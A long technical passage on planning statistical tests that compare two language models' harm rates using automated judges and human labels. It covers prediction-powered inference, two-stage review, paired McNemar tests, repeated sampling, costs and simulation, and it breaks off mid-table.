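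A developer who has run a test without a bound can still calculate how large a difference in judge errors would undo the result. Suppose the judge flagged 8.4% of 3,788 outputs from the old model and 6.7% of 3,788 from the new one. The lower end of the 95% interval for the difference is 0.5 points, so the result would no longer be significant if the judge's false-positive rate were about half a point lower on the new model. A difference of about 1.75 points in the false-positive rate would account for the whole apparent improvement. Epidemiologists call this quantitative bias analysis, and *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes a version for medical records that allows for random and systematic errors together.

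## Combining human labels with judge labels

A test that uses only judge labels needs 3,788 outputs per model in the running example, and it is valid only if the judge errs equally on both models. Labelling everything by hand avoids that assumption but takes 1,139 human labels per model. Three common methods combine both kinds of label in one test. In flag review, people read every output the judge flags. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), they label a random sample of all the outputs. In two-stage review, they read every flagged output and a random sample of the outputs the judge passed. The calculations below, except those about reviewers' mistakes, treat the human labels as correct.

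### Reviewing every flag

If reviewers read every flagged output and discard the false flags, the developer counts only the harmful outputs that the judge catches. The expected confirmed rates are therefore Se × p, or 3.6% and 1.8%. As calculated earlier, the test then needs 1,269 outputs per model, and reviewers read about 192 flagged outputs in all.

The harms the judge missed stay uncounted, so the confirmed rates are 3.6% and 1.8% on average, a tenth below the true rates. If the judge's sensitivity is the same on both models, the ratio of the two rates is still correct, so the developer can report that the rate of harm has halved.

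The comparison is biased if the judge's sensitivity differs between the two models. Suppose 3% of each model's outputs are harmful, but the judge catches 90% of the old model's harmful outputs and only 70% of the new one's. The confirmed rates are then 2.7% and 2.1% on average. With 1,269 outputs per model, the developer would wrongly find a change about 17% of the time instead of 5%, and with 10,000 per model, about 79% of the time. To protect against this, the developer needs human labels on some of the outputs the judge did not flag.

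### Correcting the judge with a random human sample

In PPI, people label a random sample of all the outputs. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 outputs from the old model and flags 840 of them, or 8.4%. People label a random 800 of the 10,000 and find 36 harmful ones, or 4.5%. The judge flagged 76 of the same 800, or 9.5%.

The human sample happens to contain more flagged outputs than the full set does, so it probably contains more harmful ones too. PPI adjusts for this:

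estimated harm rate = human share + w × (judge's flagged share of all outputs − its flagged share of the human sample)

The original version of PPI sets the weight w to 1, which gives an estimate of 4.5 + (8.4 − 9.5), or 3.4%. This adjustment is too large because many of the extra flags in the sample are false. In the old model, 43% of flagged outputs are harmful and 0.4% of passed ones are, so replacing a passed output with a flagged one adds only about 0.42 harmful outputs on average. Setting w to 0.42 gives an estimate of 4.0%.

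Whatever fixed weight the developer chooses, the estimate is right on average, because a random sample has the same expected flagged share as the full set. The weight affects only the variance. If the judge labels unlimited outputs, its flagged share of all outputs is known exactly, and with m human labels the variance is

[p(1 − p) − 2w × C + w² × q(1 − q)] / m

where C is the covariance of the human and judge labels, J × p(1 − p). This is smallest when w = C / [q(1 − q)], which comes to 0.42 for the old model and 0.27 for the new one. Substituting that weight leaves

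variance = p(1 − p) × (1 − ρ²) / m

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. Human labels alone would give p(1 − p)/m, so PPI reduces the number of labels needed by the factor 1 − ρ². At the midpoint harm rate of 3%, ρ² is 0.301, and the requirement falls from 1,139 human labels per model to 796. (Using each model's own ρ², 0.36 for the old model and 0.23 for the new one, gives 780.)

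With n judge-labelled outputs, including those that people also label, the factor becomes 1 − ρ² × (1 − m/n). The test then needs 854 human labels per model if the judge labels 5,000 outputs and 824 if it labels 10,000. Labelling still more outputs with the judge reduces this number very little. Like a test with a fixed calibration set, PPI has a power ceiling. With 500 human labels per model, power is 46% without the judge and at most about 60% with it.

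The weight is essential when harm is rare. With w fixed at 1 and unlimited judge labels, the running example needs about 1,940 human labels per model, far more than labelling by hand would take. In practice the developer has to estimate the weight from the human sample, which adds some error if the sample contains few harmful outputs.

PPI does not require the judge to have equal error rates on the two models, because each model has its own human sample and its own weight. It also uses the human labels more efficiently than the Rogan–Gladen correction. With the same random human sample and unlimited judge labels, the variance of the PPI estimate is ρ² times that of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, or about 30% at a 3% harm rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the number of labelled outputs that were harmful. Feng and colleagues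 accept less power than PPI in their test because explicitly estimating the error rates shows a developer what is wrong with a judge and helps in choosing a better one.

### How much a judge can save

In the running example, PPI reduces the number of human labels needed by only 30%, although the judge is right 95% of the time. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) considered methods that are right on average and use a random sample of outputs with both labels, plus further outputs with only yes-or-no judge labels. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, they showed that no such method has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. The judge can therefore make m human labels as informative as at most m / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone, which is 1.43 times as many in the running example.

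Their main result is that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is right no more often than the model being tested. In a safety test, the model counts as right when its output is harmless. At a 3% harm rate, the model is right 97% of the time and the judge 94.9%, so the limit applies and no correction of this kind could save more than half of the human labels.

When J is positive, the limit follows from the best weight, because that weight times J equals ρ². The weight is the judge's precision minus the harmful share of the outputs it passes, and J is at most 1, so ρ² cannot exceed the precision. The judge's mistakes are its false flags plus the harmful outputs it misses, while the model's harmful outputs are those the judge catches plus those it misses. If there are at least as many mistakes as harmful outputs, there must be at least as many false flags as true ones. Precision, and therefore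 ρ², is then at most one half.

A developer can therefore check the limit by reviewing a few dozen of the judge's flags. If most of those flags are false, the judge's labels cannot halve the number of human labels PPI needs.

High agreement with human labels does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, report the right harm rate on average, and still not reduce that number. For example, when 3% of outputs are harmful, a judge that flags 3% of outputs at random agrees with the truth 94% of the time.

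Their experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 to judge answers to exam questions and replies in conversations. Adding the judge's labels helped less than doubling the number of human labels would have, and often far less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are old, but the limit depends only on the judge's accuracy compared with the model's, so it also applies when a strong new judge evaluates an equally strong new model on tasks that are as hard to judge as to do.

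Judging is sometimes much easier than doing the task, and the limit does not apply in those cases. If the judge's error rate is a fraction ε of the model's, the maximum gain rises from 2 to 2/ε. In the running example, raising the judge's specificity from 95% to 99% increases ρ² from 0.30 to 0.65 and reduces the number of human labels PPI needs per model from 796 to about 397.

Keeping the judge's probabilities, instead of turning them into yes-or-no labels, can also help. When Dorner and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge of exam answers, every gain increased, and the gain for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge rose slightly above 2. The gain stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) also argues for using probabilities in regression analyses.

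Another option is to take the majority vote of several judges. If three judges like the one in the running example made independent mistakes, the vote would have a ρ² of 0.78, and PPI would need about 255 human labels per model. If they all made the same mistakes, PPI would need as many human labels as with a single judge. Judges often share mistakes, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that correlated errors can make a large panel only as informative as a few independent judges.

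### Reviewing the flags and a sample of the rest

Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes that every output is equally likely to get a human label. Two-stage review avoids the limit by concentrating human labels where the judge's verdict leaves the most doubt about whether an output is harmful. People review every flagged output and a random fraction f of the passed ones. As in the earlier remedy for verification bias, each harmful output they find among the flagged ones counts once, and each one they find among the passed ones counts 1/f times.

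To see how variable the estimate is, consider what one output adds to the count. It adds 1 if it is harmful and flagged, which has probability p × Se. It adds 1/f if it is harmful, passed and sampled, which has probability p × (1 − Se) × f. Otherwise it adds 0. The average is p × Se + p × (1 − Se), which is p, so missed harms no longer bias the estimate. The average of the squares is p × Se + p × (1 − Se)/f. Subtracting p² and rearranging gives the variance for one output:

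p(1 − p) + p(1 − Se) × (1/f − 1)

The second part is added because reviewers read only some of the passed outputs. Reviewers remove every false flag, so the judge's specificity does not appear, but a less specific judge gives them more outputs to read.

With f at 10%, the variances are 0.0744 for the old model and 0.0376 for the new one. The sample-size formula then gives

n = 7.849 × (0.0744 + 0.0376) / 0.02²

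or 2,198 outputs per model. (Drawing exactly 10% of the passed outputs, instead of choosing each with a 10% chance, reduces this to 2,194.) Reviewers read all the flagged outputs, 7.55% of the total on average, and a tenth of the rest, which comes to about 370 human labels per model. That is less than a third of the 1,139 needed for labelling by hand, and less than half of what PPI needs with unlimited judge labels.

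If people read every flagged output, 10% is close to the best fraction of passed outputs to read here. Reading 5% of them would require 3,376 outputs and about 411 human labels per model. Reading 20% would require 1,610 outputs and about 419 labels.

If the judge catches a smaller share of the new model's harmful outputs than of the old model's, the estimate becomes noisier but is still right on average. When the judge's sensitivity is 90% on the old model and 70% on the new one, the required sample rises from 2,198 to 2,905 outputs per model.

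Two-stage review is weak at correcting for missed harms because the correction depends on very few harmful outputs. With 2,198 outputs from the old model, reviewers read about 201 that the judge passed, and these contain 0.9 harmful ones on average. The new model's sample contains 0.4 on average. Each harmful output found raises the estimated harm rate by about 0.45 points, which is large in a test for a 2-point difference. In about 27% of tests, neither sample contains any.

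When reviewers find no harm in the passed outputs they read, the usual standard error is too small, because it is calculated as though the judge had missed nothing. Finding no harm in 201 passed outputs is still compatible, at the 95% level, with missed harms making up as much as 1.4% of the old model's outputs. A developer should report that bound next to the estimate. Lowering the judge's cut-off leaves fewer missed harms to estimate but gives reviewers more flags to read. If the judge gives scores, reviewers can also read a larger share of the outputs just below the cut-off, where missed harms are more likely, as long as the developer weights each output to account for its chance of being chosen.

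Reviewers' own mistakes are a bigger danger. If the reviewer from the earlier section, with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, errs independently of the judge, they would report about five harms in the old model's sample of 201 passed outputs. Four of those would be false, and each would count ten times. The required sample would rise from 2,198 to about 10,800 outputs per model, with about 1,800 human labels. Having the same reviewer label everything would take 2,066 labels, so nearly all of the saving would disappear. An expert can fix this by re-reading only the few passed outputs that the reviewer called harmful.

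### False findings and small human samples

Arawjo built evalstats, a free package that applies PPI to common significance tests, and simulated what happens without PPI. The simulated judges were often biased towards one of the groups being compared. Tests on their raw scores then gave false positives, meaning significant differences where none existed, even when the judge agreed closely with human raters. With yes-or-no labels, tests using a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, usually considered almost perfect agreement, gave false positives about 37% of the time.

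On rating scales, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias stands out when a judge's scores have little random noise. Judges without this bias had the intended rate of 5%, which fits the earlier finding that equal errors do not cause false positives. Replacing some of the judge's scores with human ones and analysing the mixture as if it were all human did not fix the problem. The PPI versions of nine tests kept the rate close to 5%, as long as the human-labelled items were a random sample.

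The study's example with real data concerns essays, not safety. Six language model judges scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. Trained raters had also scored every essay, and their scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). The judges' average scores showed a highly significant difference (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics appeared to differ. The judges had mainly overrated essays on one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

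A researcher who checked the judges in the usual way would not have noticed the problem, because the judges agreed with the human raters on 30 essays per topic at a weighted kappa of 0.66, a level often called substantial. With PPI and the same 120 human scores, the difference was not significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of essays for human scoring, and the PPI test was significant in 5% of them. Tests that used only the human scores produced false findings no more often, so the example shows that PPI prevents the false finding but not that it detects more real differences.

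A second demonstration, with synthetic data, shows how a biased judge can hide most of a real improvement. The judge favoured long answers, and the improved system wrote shorter ones. The true gain was 1.5 points. Over 60 simulated datasets, the raw scores showed an average gain of 0.24 points, while the corrected estimate averaged 1.46.

The recommended limits on ρ² come from simulated gains in power. At a ρ² of 0.4, PPI gave the same power as about 1.5 times as many human labels, with a lowest estimate of 1.36 times. At 0.6, the multiple was about 2.3. At 0.2, it could be as low as 1.06, which hardly justifies running a judge. Even a ρ² of 0.4 adds little to a small study, since 30 human labels and 300 judge scores are equivalent to about 47 human labels.

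Arawjo's minimum sample is harder to apply to safety tests than the limits on ρ² are. The software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels per group, and Arawjo advises at least 30. But when 3% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 40% chance of containing no harmful outputs. A sample would need about 330 labeled outputs to contain ten harmful ones on average.

A small sample can also make a poor judge look perfect. The judge in the running example has about a 20% chance of labelling all 30 outputs correctly. If it did, evalstats' implementation of PPI would treat the judge as perfect, although more than half of its flags are false. Arawjo acknowledges this problem and suggests adding two imaginary outputs to each group's human sample, one that the judge wrongly flagged and one that it wrongly passed.

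### Choosing a design by its cost

If c is the cost of producing an output and having the judge label it, h is the cost of a human label, and r is the share of outputs that people label, a test of two models costs

total cost = 2n × (c + r × h)

The developer can calculate n and r for each design and compare the total costs. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 as an example price for one human judgement. Suppose an output and its judge label together cost 5 cents. The table gives the cost of each design in the running example, to the nearest $100. For simplicity, every design includes the 5 cents per output.

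| Design | Outputs per model | Human labels per model | Total cost | Required of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans label everything | 1,139 | 1,139 | $11,500 | Nothing |
| Judge alone | 3,788 | 0 | $400 | Equal sensitivity and specificity |
| Flag review | 1,269 | 96 | $1,100 | Equal sensitivity |
| PPI | 5,564 | 848 | $9,000 | Nothing |
| Two-stage review, 10% | 2,198 | 369 | $3,900 | Nothing |

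The costs for the judge alone and for flag review exclude any labels needed to check that the error rates are equal. Flag review is better if the developer can be confident that the judge's sensitivity is nearly the same on both models. If the sensitivity could differ by up to 5 points, the wider safety margin described earlier raises the cost of flag review to about $1,600. If it could differ by up to 20 points, guaranteeing 80% power raises the cost to about $9,700, and two-stage review is much cheaper.

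PPI uses human labels inefficiently here because most of them go to outputs that are almost certainly harmless. But its random sample shows directly how common each kind of harm is, and the sample remains fair if the developer later replaces the judge, because the old judge did not influence which outputs people read.

The PPI row uses the cheapest mixture of human and judge labels. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a formula for that mixture. For a judge with the best weight, it says that people should label a share of outputs equal to

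r = √[(c/h) × (1 − ρ²) / ρ²]

which is 15% in the running example. The share rises if human labels become cheaper or the judge becomes worse. If ρ² is below c / (c + h), people should label everything and the developer should not use the judge.

The weight matters in this formula too. Angelopoulos and colleagues state it in terms of the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human label. For raw yes-or-no labels, that difference is the judge's error rate, which is 0.0515 at a 3% harm rate. This is larger than the variance of the true labels, 0.0291, so the best choice under the formula would be to label everything by hand. The developer first has to replace each verdict with the probability of harm it implies, 36% for a flag and 0.3% for a pass. This reduces the average squared difference to 0.020, which is below the variance and makes the judge useful again.

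They also show that an output's chance of human review should be proportional to the judge's typical error on outputs of that kind (the square root of the average squared error), and that people should always read the most uncertain outputs. For the judge in the running example, people should read flagged outputs about eight times as often as passed ones. At the prices above, the best plan has people read about half of the flagged outputs and 6% of the passed ones. It needs about 3,600 outputs and 340 human labels per model. It costs only about 3% less than two-stage review, so a developer loses little by having people read every flagged output.

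In one of their experiments, which compared the quality of two chatbots' answers, choosing outputs this way reached a given precision at about 40% of the usual cost. However, the expensive labels in that experiment came from a larger language model, not people. On a question-answering task with human labels, choosing outputs by the judge's uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random, because the judge's stated uncertainty varied little between outputs.

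These formulas all need values that the developer does not know at the start. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest taking the values from an earlier, similar comparison, or having people label the first 200 outputs and estimating the values from those labels. The glide-py software tutorial *Cost estimates available* likewise calculates the share of human labels from a small labelled set. At a 3% harm rate, 200 outputs contain only about six harmful ones, so the developer should work out the cost for a range of plausible judge sensitivities before choosing a design.

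Work published in 2026 has mostly turned to the related problem of dividing a budget among queries to automated judges. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* allocates more queries to the items on which a judge's scores vary most. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends this to several judges with different prices, where some judges may be more reliable on certain topics. Querying a judge more often does not correct a mistake that it makes every time.

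## Handling paired prompts and repeated samples, and checking the plan by simulation

The sample sizes so far apply when each model answers its own random set of prompts, once each. Most evaluators instead give both models the same prompts, which usually reduces the sample size needed. Many also collect several outputs per prompt, but these tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of outputs to different prompts.

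In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied to language models the methods that statisticians in other fields had long used for paired prompts and repeated samples. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question and treating related questions as groups. The formulas don't account for errors in the scores, so a developer who uses a judge has to account for its errors separately.

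### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose the two models in the running example answer the same prompts, and both outputs are harmful on 1.5% of them. Every prompt then falls into one of four groups:

| | New output harmful | New output harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old output harmful | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Old output harmless | 0.5% | 95.5% | 96% |
| Total | 2% | 98% | 100% |

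McNemar's test (1947) uses only the prompts on which the two models' outputs differ in harmfulness. If the models are equally harmful, the harmful output on each of these prompts is equally likely to come from either model. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the old model's output is harmful, and c the number on which only the new model's is. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives an exact form of the test, which compares b with the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses, and an approximate form, which compares (b − c) / √(b + c) with the usual 1.96.

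To find the sample size, score each prompt +1 if only the old output is harmful, −1 if only the new one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is p1 − p2, and the average squared score is the share of prompts on which the outputs differ, d. The variance is therefore d − (p1 − p2)², which gives

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × [d − (p1 − p2)²] / (p1 − p2)²

With d at 3%, the variance is 0.0296 and the developer needs 581 prompts, compared with 1,139 per model when the prompts are separate. The variance is lower because the two models tend to produce harmful outputs on the same prompts. The covariance of the two labels is 0.015 − 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0142, and subtracting twice that from the old sum of variances, 0.058, gives 0.0296.

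The 1.5% overlap is an assumption, but it agrees with published data. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score. At a 3% harm rate, p(1 − p) is 0.0291, almost the same as the 0.0296 here. Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so a developer should still check the overlap on harmful outputs.

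Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired formula needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the unpaired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula does subtract the covariance.) Kotawala also warns against a common mistake, which is to take a power calculator's sample size for each model and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the models. Some calculators leave the user to supply a factor of two, so this gives only half the required sample. The correlation is also limited by the harm rates. At rates of 4% and 2% it cannot exceed 0.70, so no data could match a plan that assumes 0.8.

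### How judge errors weaken the benefit of pairing

With the judge from the running example, pairing reduces the requirement only from 3,788 outputs per model to 3,231. Suppose the judge's mistakes on a prompt's two outputs are independent once the true labels are known. The expected product of the two flags then depends on the true labels alone, and the covariance of the judge's labels is

J² × covariance of the true labels

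or 0.7225 × 0.0142, which is 0.0103. The variances of the judge's labels add to 0.1395. Subtracting twice the covariance leaves 0.1189, a fall of only 15%. The judge shrinks the covariance and also adds false flags to the variance, so the correlation between the two models' labels drops from 0.52 to 0.15. The true labels differ on 3% of prompts, but the judge's labels differ on 11.9%, mostly because it wrongly flags one of two harmless outputs.

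The judge may instead make the same mistake on both outputs, for example by flagging any answer to a question about bomb disposal. These shared false flags cancel in a paired comparison. The table shows the effect when the judge's mistakes are correlated on prompts where both outputs are harmless or both are harmful, with its sensitivity and specificity held fixed.

| Correlation between the judge's mistakes | Prompts on which its labels differ | Prompts needed |
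|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 3,231 |
| 0.2 | 10.1% | 2,723 |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 1,962 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 693 |

A developer shouldn't assume a high correlation just because some topics are harder for the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs on half the prompts and 8% on the other half, the correlation is only about 0.02, and the test still needs about 3,180 prompts.

Removing the false flags restores most of the benefit of pairing. If accurate reviewers check every flag, as in the flag-review design, pairing reduces the requirement from 1,269 outputs per model to 712. But pairing does not remove the bias from unequal judge errors, and it can raise the chance of finding a false difference. In the earlier example, where the judge's false-positive rate is one percentage point higher on the new model, a test with 3,788 outputs per model finds a false change 34% of the time with separate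 prompts and about 39% with shared ones.

A developer can estimate d for the judge's labels without any human labels, by running the judge on a pilot and counting the prompts on which its two labels differ. The developer can also do this during the test. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) prove in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* that researchers can revise the sample size halfway through without raising the false-alarm rate, provided they look only at how many pairs differ and not at which treatment the differences favour. Suppose the developer planned for 3,231 prompts, expecting the judge's two labels to differ on 119 of the first 1,000. If they differ on only 73, the test needs about 1,975 prompts.

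An early review can be wasteful because the estimated share of differing pairs is noisy. In simulations based on a glaucoma surgery trial, Schepers and colleagues found that reviewing the data after 15 patients led to an average total of 96 patients, and reviewing after 60 led to 79. The trial would have needed 72 if the researchers had known that share from the start.

### Collecting several outputs for each prompt

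A model may answer the same prompt safely one time and harmfully the next, so evaluators often sample it repeatedly. If a developer collects k outputs per prompt and treats them all as independent, the standard error is too small. The variance of the measured rate has to be multiplied by the design effect:

1 + (k − 1) × within-prompt correlation

where the correlation is between the labels of two outputs to the same prompt. At a correlation of 0, every output counts in full. At 1, the extra outputs add nothing.

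For the running example, suppose the within-prompt correlation of the true labels is 0.6 for each model. If the outputs are drawn independently, this correlation must be at least about as high as the correlation between the two models, which was 0.52. With perfect labels and five outputs per prompt, the design effect is 3.4. The judge's independent mistakes lower the correlation of its labels to 0.6 × ρ² = 0.18, which reduces the design effect to 1.72. With separate prompts for each model, the developer needs about 6,520 outputs per model instead of 3,788. Ignoring the grouping of outputs by prompt would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

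If the judge also tends to repeat its false flags on the same prompt, the design effect is larger. A correlation of 0.3 between those mistakes raises the requirement to about 9,500 outputs. Shared mistakes increase the number of outputs needed when the two models are tested on separate prompts, but a paired test needs fewer outputs when the judge makes the same mistakes on both models.

The simplest way to handle both pairing and repetition is to average each model's labels on each prompt, then analyse the difference between the two averages as a single observation per prompt. In Miller's formula, the variance of that difference is the sum of a fixed part, which repeated sampling cannot reduce, and a part that shrinks as 1/k, where k is the number of samples per prompt from each model. For the judge in the running example, the fixed part is 0.0046 and the other is 0.1143/k.

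| Design | Prompts, perfect labels | Prompts, running judge | Outputs per model, running judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, 1 output each | 1,139 | 3,788 | 3,788 |
| Separate prompts, 5 outputs each | 774 | 1,304 | 6,520 |
| Same prompts, 1 output each | 581 | 3,231 | 3,231 |
| Same prompts, 5 outputs each | 217 | 747 | 3,735 |
| Same prompts, 10 outputs each | 172 | 437 | 4,370 |

Combining paired prompts with repeated sampling is useful when good prompts are scarce. Sampling five outputs for each shared prompt cuts the number of prompts needed by more than three-quarters and adds only 16% to the number of outputs. Wang found the same pattern on a test of 164 programming questions. Two typical models had to differ by 11 points to reach significance with separate analyses, by 8 with pairing alone, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Lowering the model's temperature, which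 controls how random its outputs are, is not a substitute. Miller warns that it changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variance between questions.

Prompts can also resemble each other, as when a safety test contains twenty paraphrases of one request or applies one attack template to many requests. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases when it calculates uncertainty. McNemar's test also needs an adjustment for related prompts, because it assumes that prompts are independent.

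Resampling whole groups works badly when there are few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Intervals from resampling the ten templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. On a coding benchmark, intervals for 40 tasks contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two software projects, and never when they came from one.

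Qiu therefore estimates the within-group correlation from other data before the test. On the coding benchmark, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical loss of precision to within 3% for designs with at least two projects. The correlation there was only about 0.03, but even a small correlation can add a lot of variance when groups are large. If 1,600 safety prompts consisted of 40 variations on each of 40 requests, a correlation of 0.03 would more than double the variance.

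### Running the judge more than once

Repeated judging reduces the judge's random mistakes, which would probably not recur on another reading, but not the systematic mistakes it makes every time.

The next table gives the number of outputs needed per model, with separate prompts, if the developer has the running judge label each output three times and takes the majority label.

| The judge's mistakes | One reading | Majority of three |
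|---|---|---|
| All random | 3,788 | 1,467 |
| Half random, half systematic | 3,788 | 2,403 |
| All systematic | 3,788 | 3,788 |

In the middle row, half of the false flags fall on outputs that the judge always flags, and half of the missed harms are on outputs that it always misses. Even unlimited readings would reduce the requirement only to 2,288. To see which row applies, the developer can rerun the judge on outputs that people have found harmless. About 5% of its false flags will recur if the mistakes are all random, compared with about half in the middle row.

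Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured these sources of variation on 141 outputs from a safety benchmark, labelled by three language-model judges. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular outputs for another 16.7%. Random variation between repeated readings accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design with eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

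These figures describe one overall safety score from only three judges, and much of a strict judge's effect cancels when that judge compares two models. Messing's results are still a good reason to pay for a second judge or human labels before a fourth reading by the same judge.

### Exact tests when few prompts differ

With perfect labels and 581 prompts, the developer expects the two outputs to get different labels on only about 17 prompts, too few for the normal approximation to be accurate. The exact McNemar test has about 77% power at this sample size instead of the planned 80%, and needs about 615 prompts to reach 80%.

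To calculate the exact power, the developer finds the power for each possible number of differing prompts and averages the results, weighting each by its probability. The power does not rise steadily with the number of differing prompts. It is 86% with 17, 80% with 19 and 90% with 20, because the pass mark has to be a whole number, as in the test against a fixed limit. At least 13 of 17 differing prompts have to favour the new model, or at least 15 of 19. In this test, though, averaging smooths out most of the unevenness.

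With five or fewer differing prompts, the exact two-sided test can never find a change. This limit matters because many safety tests use few prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that researchers sometimes use as few as 40. For the running example with 100 prompts and perfect labels, the normal formula gives a power of 21%, but the exact test's power is under 3%. Even with 500 prompts, power is only about 20% when the running example's judge labels the outputs.

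The exact test is also stricter than necessary. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result in the p-value. They describe it as a balance between strict exact methods and approximate ones that can produce too many false positives. The developer should choose the version before seeing the data, because the choice can change whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. In one leaderboard comparison that Kotawala examined, the approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test 0.054.

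### Checking the plan by simulation

A simulation can account for all of a study's complications at once, including any that a power formula leaves out. It generates artificial data with known true harm rates and counts how often the planned analysis gets the right answer. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used simulation to estimate the power of McNemar's test on language tasks. In its worked example, power was about 25% with a test set of 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000.

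For a test that uses a judge, the steps are:

1. Draw the true harms. With one output per prompt, assign each prompt to one of the four groups in the first table. With several, first draw each model's probability of harm on that prompt, then draw the outputs. Wang found that a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p fits the variation between questions well, and it implies a within-prompt correlation of 0.5. The two models' probabilities should be correlated, since a prompt that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other.
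2. Draw the judge's sensitivity and specificity from distributions that reflect the calibration data. If the judge caught 45 of 50 harmful examples and passed 190 of 200 harmless ones, beta distributions with parameters 45 and 5, and 190 and 10, are reasonable choices. Their standard deviations are 4.2 and 1.5 points.
3. Generate the judge's labels and any human labels, including shared mistakes if they are plausible.
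4. Run the exact analysis in the plan, with the same corrections, exclusions and test.
5. Record whether the analysis reports a change, and in which direction.
6. Repeat the whole process 10,000 times. The share of runs that detect the true change is the power, with a standard error of about 0.4 points when the power is 80%.
7. Set the two true harm rates equal and repeat, to find the false-alarm rate.
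8. Repeat everything for several sample sizes and for pessimistic error rates.

In the second step, the developer should draw the error rates once for each simulated study. Drawing them again for every output would average out the uncertainty, as though the judge were known to have exactly 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the two models share one draw of the judge's error rates. If they do, the paired test with 3,231 prompts keeps its 5% false-alarm rate. If the developer has calibrated the judge on each model separately, with 50 harmful and 200 harmless examples per model, and draws separate error rates, the false-alarm rate rises to about 59% by the normal approximation. So few calibration examples can't rule out a large difference between the judge's error rates on the two models, so the plan needs the bound or the human labels described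 earlier.

### Averaging power over uncertain inputs

Assurance is the power averaged over the plausible values of the uncertain inputs. In a simulation that draws new error rates for every run, it is the share of runs that detect the change. An ordinary power calculation uses one set of inputs as if they were certain.

With the calibration data above and shared error rates, the paired test with 3,231 prompts has an assurance of about 80%, the same as its planned power, because the chance that the judge is better than expected offsets the chance that it is worse. But the power varies widely around this average. It is 93% if the specificity is 97%, 68% if it is 93%, and 53% if it is 90%, and it is below two-thirds in about one draw in ten. A plan should therefore report the power under the worst plausible error rates as well as the assurance.

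A developer should fix the true change at the smallest one that matters. If they instead average power over optimistic guesses about how much safer the new model is, the average can be high even when the chance of detecting a small improvement is poor, because large improvements are easier to detect.

Hársfalvi simulated power with estimated error rates in the earlier hepatitis example. The manufacturer had measured the test's specificity on 1,612 samples and its sensitivity on 425, so allowing for uncertainty in the error rates raised the required group size only from 155 to 159. Allowing for up to 15% of patients dropping out raised it to 185. Evaluators also lose data, such as when a model returns an error or an output is too long for the judge, so the simulation should remove outputs at a realistic rate.

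### A complete plan for the running example

The plan has to detect a fall from 4% to 2% even if the judge is worse at catching the new model's harms, so it uses two-stage review and gives both models the same prompts. The developer writes the definition of harm, the test and the sample size into the plan before collecting any outputs.

Each model answers 1,600 independently chosen prompts once, with the same settings. The judge labels all 3,200 outputs, with its version, instructions and cut-off fixed. Reviewers then read every flagged output (about 240) and a random 20% of the passed ones (about 590), without seeing which model wrote an output or what the judge decided. An expert re-reads every output that the judge passed but a reviewer called harmful.

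For each prompt, the developer subtracts the new model's weighted harm count from the old model's. A harmful output counts as 1 if the judge flagged it and 5 if it came from the 20% sample of passed outputs. The average of these differences estimates the change in the harm rate, and a test compares that average with its standard error. The table gives the number of prompts needed for 80% power and the power with 1,600 prompts.

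| What is true | Prompts for 80% power | Power with 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
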